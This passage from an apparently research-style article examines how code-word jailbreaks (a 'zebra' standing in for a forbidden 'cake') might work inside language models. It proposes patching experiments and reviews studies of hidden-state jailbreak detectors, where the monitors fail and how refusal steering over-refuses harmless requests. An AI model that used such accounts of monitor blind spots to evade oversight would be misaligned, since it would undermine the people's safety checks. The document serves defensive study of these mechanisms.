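A short question would give a clearer score than a whole recipe. Researchers could ask whether a zebra needs yeast, if neither set of sentences mentions yeast. Bread usually needs yeast and cake usually doesn't, so the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no" shows which meaning the model used. They could then calculate Wang's $R$, with the cake prompt as the starting point and the bread prompt as the target.

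Choosing the layer is harder, because later layers may rebuild the old state if researchers change "zebra" only once, in an early layer. In the earlier example with one number for "animal" and one for "dessert", two layers moved "zebra" from (1, 0) to (1.44, 1.76). If researchers reset it to (1, 0) after the first layer, the second layer still adds (0.2, 0.8) from the context. "Zebra" then ends at (1.2, 0.8), which restores much of the dessert meaning. To prevent this, researchers should also insert the matching state after every later layer.

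In a late layer, an exchange at "zebra" may not change the answer because other tokens have already copied the relevant information, but this could itself be informative. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the original word became decodable at the substitute only from layer 55 of 80. If exchanges at "zebra" stopped affecting the answer at layer 40, the meaning decoded at layer 55 would have no effect on that answer. Exchanges that still changed the recipe at layer 55 would be strong evidence that the model used the information there.

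Another exchange tests refusal. In a model that refuses cake recipes, researchers would put an ordinary "cake" state in place of "zebra" from an early layer onwards. They should take it from a harmless sentence such as "She ate the cake", since a state from a refused request might already contain a refusal signal. Developers could make the test possible by training an open model to refuse cake recipes. The explanations predict different results:

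| Explanation | "Zebra" as bread, put into the cake prompt | "Zebra" as cake, put into the savannah prompt | Ordinary "cake", put in place of "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remapping | Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Refusal |
| Late lookup | Cake recipe | Text about the animal | Refusal |
| Misreading | Little change | Text about the animal, perhaps with baking cues | Refusal |
| Recognition without refusal | Depends on how the model identified the cake | Same | Cake recipe |
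| Harmfulness suppression | Depends on how the model identified the cake | Same | Cake recipe |

Researchers could separate late lookup from misreading with a prompt that substitutes "zebra" for "cake" and "giraffe" for "bread". They would replace the hidden state at the last "zebra" with a "giraffe" state from the savannah prompt, which has nothing to do with baking. The model should give a bread recipe if it looks up meanings late, but the swap should make little difference if it responds only to loose cues about baking.

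Each exchange needs controls. Substituting a random vector of the same size shows whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Substituting a state from an unrelated word, such as "bicycle", shows whether the result depends on the meaning. Putting the bread-sense "zebra" state at a neighbouring token shows whether the position matters. David and Fomin found that misplaced patches in the earliest layers could still change the answer, so an effect in those layers is weak evidence about "zebra" itself.

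If exchanging the hidden state of the last "zebra" alone has no effect, researchers should also exchange the states of the earlier ones, since Wang's results suggest that several tokens may contribute. But the more states they exchange, the harder it is to attribute a positive result to any one word. Exchanging the states of every token would turn the cake prompt into the bread prompt.

### Side effects and misleading directions

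A patch can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the inserted state may not fit its new context and may create a combination unlike anything the model normally produces. A "zebra" from the savannah in the middle of a baking text might disrupt the model's processing enough to stop it from giving the recipe. The recipe disappearing is therefore weaker evidence than bread replacing it. Patching can also miss a circuit that the model normally uses, because changing that circuit may have no effect if others do the same job.

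Attempts to repair jailbreaks can have broad side effects. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested steering towards refusal, though they call it activation patching. They collected jailbreaks that had worked on particular models. For each one, they built a set of similar harmful prompts and ten harmless prompts that shared either its form or its alarming words. For the forbidden cake, the harmless prompts might be "how do I make a kite?" and "who invented cake?"

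On Llama-3.1-8B, one steering method raised refusals of the harmful prompts from 31% to 82%. The model also answered fewer of the harmless neighbours, 71% instead of 97%, though its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. With a broader method, Gemma-3-4B answered only 28% of the harmless neighbours. Restoring refusals can therefore easily make a model refuse harmless requests too, and an ordinary capability test may not reveal this. In the swap test, researchers should apply the same change to a request for a kite after the same baking sentences, to see whether the model also refuses that request.

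Exchanging whole states adds another uncertainty because, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* points out, a state combines meaning, context and the progress of the computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a narrower method, which exchanges only a state's values along the directions for two words. If the state at "zebra" had a value of 1 for the animal word and 3 for "cake", the exchange would make them 3 and 1 without changing the rest of the state. Making this exchange in each layer would test the decoded meaning more directly than inserting a whole new state.

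Narrow changes can mislead in a different way. Yu and colleagues cite a warning from Makelov and colleagues (2024) that changing part of a hidden state can activate dormant pathways, which the model doesn't use in normal operation. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when "zebra" means "cake" and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary prompts, and raising it makes the model write a cake recipe. The "cake" state is then $c = (1, 0)$ and the ordinary "zebra" state is $z = (0, 0)$. Exchanging the whole state doesn't affect whether the model writes a cake recipe, because the second number stays at 0.

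Now suppose researchers choose the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and copy only the value along it:

$$z' = z + v\,\big(v \cdot (c - z)\big) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The second number is now 0.5, and the model writes a cake recipe. The direction combines a number that the model ignores with one that never differed between the prompts. It separates the two meanings, and changing it changes the answer, so it wrongly appears to be what the model uses.

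Similar caution applies to the tool experiment by Yu and colleagues. Their direction was meant to separate commands from mere text, but both prompts in each pair were commands, one for the weather and one for a sum. Swapping the values along this direction still changed which tool the model chose, so the direction probably carried other information too. Yu and colleagues claim only that the model is sensitive to changes along it. Researchers should be just as careful about what they claim for a "cake" direction at "zebra", and they should be suspicious if changing the value along it alters the recipe but swapping the whole state does not.

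## What detectors of jailbreaks add

Several research groups have built detectors that use a model's hidden states to tell jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. If harmfulness suppression made the hidden states of a jailbroken request identical to those of a harmless one, these detectors should fail. They often work, so the resemblance can't be complete, although a detector can work without picking up any sign of harm.

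A working detector is good evidence against suppression only if it responds to what the request means rather than how the prompt looks. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for "odd format" and one for "forbidden request". In a model that refuses cake recipes, harmless questions are at (0, 0) and a plain request for a cake recipe is at (0, 1). A jailbreak that hid the harm completely but gave the prompt an unusual format would put the request at (1, 0). A detector trained on jailbreaks and harmless questions would separate them perfectly by the first number, even though the second is 0 for both.

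The matched baking texts, in which "zebra" stands for either "cake" or "bread", could test this. A detector that responds to meaning would flag only the cake text, while one that responds to format would flag both or neither. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### A third group of hidden states

In models that take images and text, the hidden states of jailbroken requests can differ from those of both harmless requests and refused ones. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* reports this for LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, based on the hidden states of the last token. Each harmful request stated its aim openly in the text and came with an image. At layer 19 of LLaVA, the dimension along which the hidden states varied most separated harmless requests from harmful ones, whether or not the model refused. The next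 dimension separated refused requests from answered ones. Probes distinguished all three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers.

The difference between refused and answered requests is expected, because the last token's hidden state produces the first word of the answer. The more informative result is that the answered requests stayed on the harmful side of the first dimension. This supports the view that the model can recognize a request as harmful without refusing it, as do the safety warnings in many of the answers.

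Adding the direction from the average refused request to the average jailbroken one made LLaVA answer 68 to 80% of the requests it had refused, so the direction affects behaviour. Directions computed from three datasets and three kinds of image were similar (cosine similarity above 0.7 for every pair), which suggests they don't each reflect only the quirks of one dataset. Harmless inputs hardly moved along the direction, but they came from ordinary tests of image understanding and science knowledge and didn't imitate the format of an attack.

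The zebra request is less like these openly harmful requests than like those where the text leaves out the harmful word and the image supplies it. A harmless version would be "show me how to make this" with a picture of a cake. Earlier studies concluded that models struggle to tell harmful inputs of this kind from harmless ones. The researchers object that removing the word changes the text as well as the image, and that some harms are hard to infer from a picture. That is a fair objection to blaming the image, but the zebra request also leaves out the word, so models may still struggle with it. The researchers' direction separated answered requests from refused ones even when the harm was only in the image. However, both groups were harmful, so this doesn't show that the model could tell them from harmless requests.

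### Detection in models without refusal training

Text-only jailbreaks also leave traces in hidden states. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained a separate classifier for each layer of eight models, including versions of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They arranged the hidden states from one layer in a block of numbers, with one axis for prompts, one for tokens and one for the entries of each hidden state. They then approximated the block as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

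$$X_{ntd} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{dr}$$

Here $a_{nr}$ measures how strongly pattern $r$ appears in prompt $n$, so the method reduces each prompt to 20 numbers. A simple classifier could use these numbers to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of jailbreaks it finds with the share of prompts it flags that are jailbreaks, were high in every model, starting from early layers.

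Three of the eight models were trained only to predict text. They may still represent harm, but they were not trained on which requests to refuse. Most of the jailbreaks in the data assigned the model a persona or told it to ignore its rules, and that wording is easy to tell from an ordinary question. We would therefore expect a detector of format to find jailbreaks early, even in a model without refusal training.

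Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifiers to interfere with jailbreaks. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed, and skipped any layer where the classifier put the probability of a jailbreak above 70%. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, although they counted broken or repetitive text as a stopped jailbreak. Of 100 harmless prompts, 94 still received normal answers. But harmless prompts would usually trigger less skipping, so the comparison doesn't show whether the skipped layers had anything to do with harm. Skipping the same layers for harmless prompts would help test this.

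### Separating a request's goal from its framing

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, tried to separate a prompt's goal (what the user wants) from its framing (how the prompt presents it). For example, someone could ask for a cake recipe directly or as part of a film script. They made 6,269 prompts by having GPT-4.1 vary either the goal or the framing of existing jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They trained a small network to turn a hidden state into two lists of numbers, one that should be similar for prompts with the same goal and another that should be similar for prompts with the same framing.

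The two lists only partly separated the goal from the framing. On Llama-3-8B, the goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal list, and the framing accounted for 18%. In the framing list, the framing accounted for 22% and the goal for 18%, so that list contained almost as much information about the goal as about the framing. Farzam and colleagues intended some overlap, since not every goal suits every framing.

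Their detector uses only the framing list. It measures how unusual a prompt's framing is compared with about 1,200 harmless prompts, and flags prompts beyond the 95th percentile. Across eight models, accuracy was 58 to 82% when the detector read the last layer, and 74 to 94% when the researchers chose the layer that best separated harmful from harmless examples. An earlier detector, JBShield, reached 59 to 75%. Farzam and colleagues see the reliance on framing as a strength because the detector should also work for new goals. That reliance also makes its success weak evidence about whether the model represented a harmful goal.

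The goal list might be more useful for the zebra case. Researchers could train the network on plain requests for cakes and breads, then check whether the goal list for a zebra request is closer to the list for a cake request or a bread request. The published results don't show that this would work, because prompts with the same goal probably often share the words that name it.

### Directions learned from stories

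A detector can avoid learning the format of known attacks if it is trained without them. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) found directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, using about two million short stories written by language models. Each concept and its opposite appeared in stories with the same setting, genre and language, and the direction was the difference between the average hidden states for the two concepts. The directions still worked for languages and genres that the researchers had left out.

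They then studied jailbreaks that add an optimised string of seemingly meaningless text to an openly harmful request. In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, they measured how the string changed the hidden state of the last template token, before the model began its answer. The largest changes were towards concepts such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure". If these directions measure how harmful the request appears to the model, the string made it appear more harmful, whereas suppression predicts that it would appear less harmful.

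They may instead measure what the model is about to do. A model about to give a forbidden recipe should be further along a "harmful-content generation" direction than one about to refuse, whether or not it has judged the request. Zhao and colleagues found that this same token mostly reflected refusal, not harmfulness. The researchers also chose the 1,036 pairs for their relevance to AI safety, so it is less surprising that safety concepts were among those that changed most. Adding the same strings to harmless requests would show whether the changes depend on the request being harmful.

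The directions affect the models' answers. Steering against them lowered the average harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B's answers by 85%, compared with 28% for random directions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reductions were 41% and 2%. Under this steering, the models refused at most 0.6% of ordinary harmless prompts. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high reading may come from a nearby direction, so it doesn't prove that the named concept is active.

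### Testing for format

The four studies differ in how well they rule out format as the explanation:

| Study | Tested on other kinds of attack? | Tested on harmless prompts in the attack's format? |
|---|---|---|
| *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* | Yes, including other datasets | No, on ordinary image questions |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | No, the test jailbreaks came from the collection behind the training set | No |
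| Farzam and colleagues | Mostly variations on one collection | No separate result |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | The directions came from stories, not attacks | No, on ordinary instructions |

The missing test matters because detectors have done badly on it elsewhere. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that told harmful requests from ordinary instructions with at least 98% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. The probes labelled most of these harmless versions harmful, and accuracy fell to between 8 and 37%. When GPT-4o reworded those versions to remove the typical sentence patterns, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%.

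A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original test. The probes had evidently learned patterns that worked on their training data. The hidden states may still contain information about harm. Chowdhury and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests within the same roleplay and found a clear difference that the roleplay format can't explain. Developers can also train detectors on harmless examples that look like attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes doing this with conversations that resemble gradual attacks but never become malicious.

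Testing on unfamiliar data gives a less extreme result. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets totalling 105,000 prompts and left each dataset out of training in turn. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Chance is 0.5, so much of what the probe learned carried over. But another classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was often enough to classify a prompt correctly.

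A detector that passed both tests could still fail on the zebra prompt, because directions can change meaning over a long context, as they did in Gemma.

### What a monitor would have to read

If the remapping explanation is correct, a monitor has to read the right layers and tokens. In Yona and colleagues' results, the original word appeared only in later layers, and almost only at the substitute word and the token before it. Any word could be the substitute, so a monitor would have to read every token in the later layers. Yona and colleagues call for monitoring that follows meanings through all the layers, but they don't test any defence.

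Probing at a fixed token position is unreliable even for ordinary jailbreaks. On one of the datasets that Fomin left out, a probe's accuracy was 65% at the last template token and 43% at the end of the user's message. On another, the accuracies were 29% and 71%, respectively.

Reading more positions creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a monitor takes $n$ independent readings and each has a false-alarm rate of $a$, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless prompt is

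$$1-(1-a)^n$$

With $a$ at 0.1%, reading one layer at each of 200 tokens gives a false alarm in 18% of harmless prompts. Reading 20 layers raises this to 98%. The real figures would be lower because neighbouring tokens and layers have similar hidden states, but the monitor would still need a much stricter threshold for each reading. It would then miss more real cases, especially if the mixture account is right and the harmful meaning is weak.

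Keeping false alarms low is difficult with existing detectors. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four models and twelve kinds of jailbreak. When they set a linear probe's threshold to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless instructions, the same threshold gave 12 to 20% on prompts from real users. With thresholds set on real prompts to allow only 1% false alarms, the best average detection rate was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3-8B, even though that probe's AUC was 0.938.

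At such a false-alarm rate, most alarms would be wrong when jailbreaks are rare. If one in 10,000 requests were a jailbreak, this probe would catch about 42 of the 100 jailbreaks in a million requests and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

Adding zebra texts to a detector's examples might not be a good solution either, since it could weaken detection of other jailbreaks. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested compares each prompt with a set of reference examples. Adding examples of one kind of jailbreak raised its detection of that kind from about 1% or less to 100% on two models, but average detection of the other eleven kinds fell from 79% to 73% on one of those models and from 56% to 49% on the other. On a third model, detection of the added kind didn't improve, and the average for the others fell from 47% to 10%.

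The Gemini probes were deliberately trained without long contexts because including them would have required much more computing power and infrastructure. A monitor for remapping would need some training on long contexts, since a word's new meaning comes from earlier sentences.

Besides finding the hidden word, a monitor would have to connect its meaning to what the user is asking for. In the model that refuses cake recipes, a monitor could decode "cake" from a harmless question about who invented it. A monitor that flagged any word whose meaning changed between layers would flag "bank" in a sentence about a river, and code names that people use in games and stories.

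The other explanations call for different monitors. If the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse, a monitor could look for the harm signal where the model represents the request, without finding a substitute word. If the model misinterprets the request, the prompt's hidden states don't contain a complete harmful request, so the monitor would have to check the answer as the model writes it.
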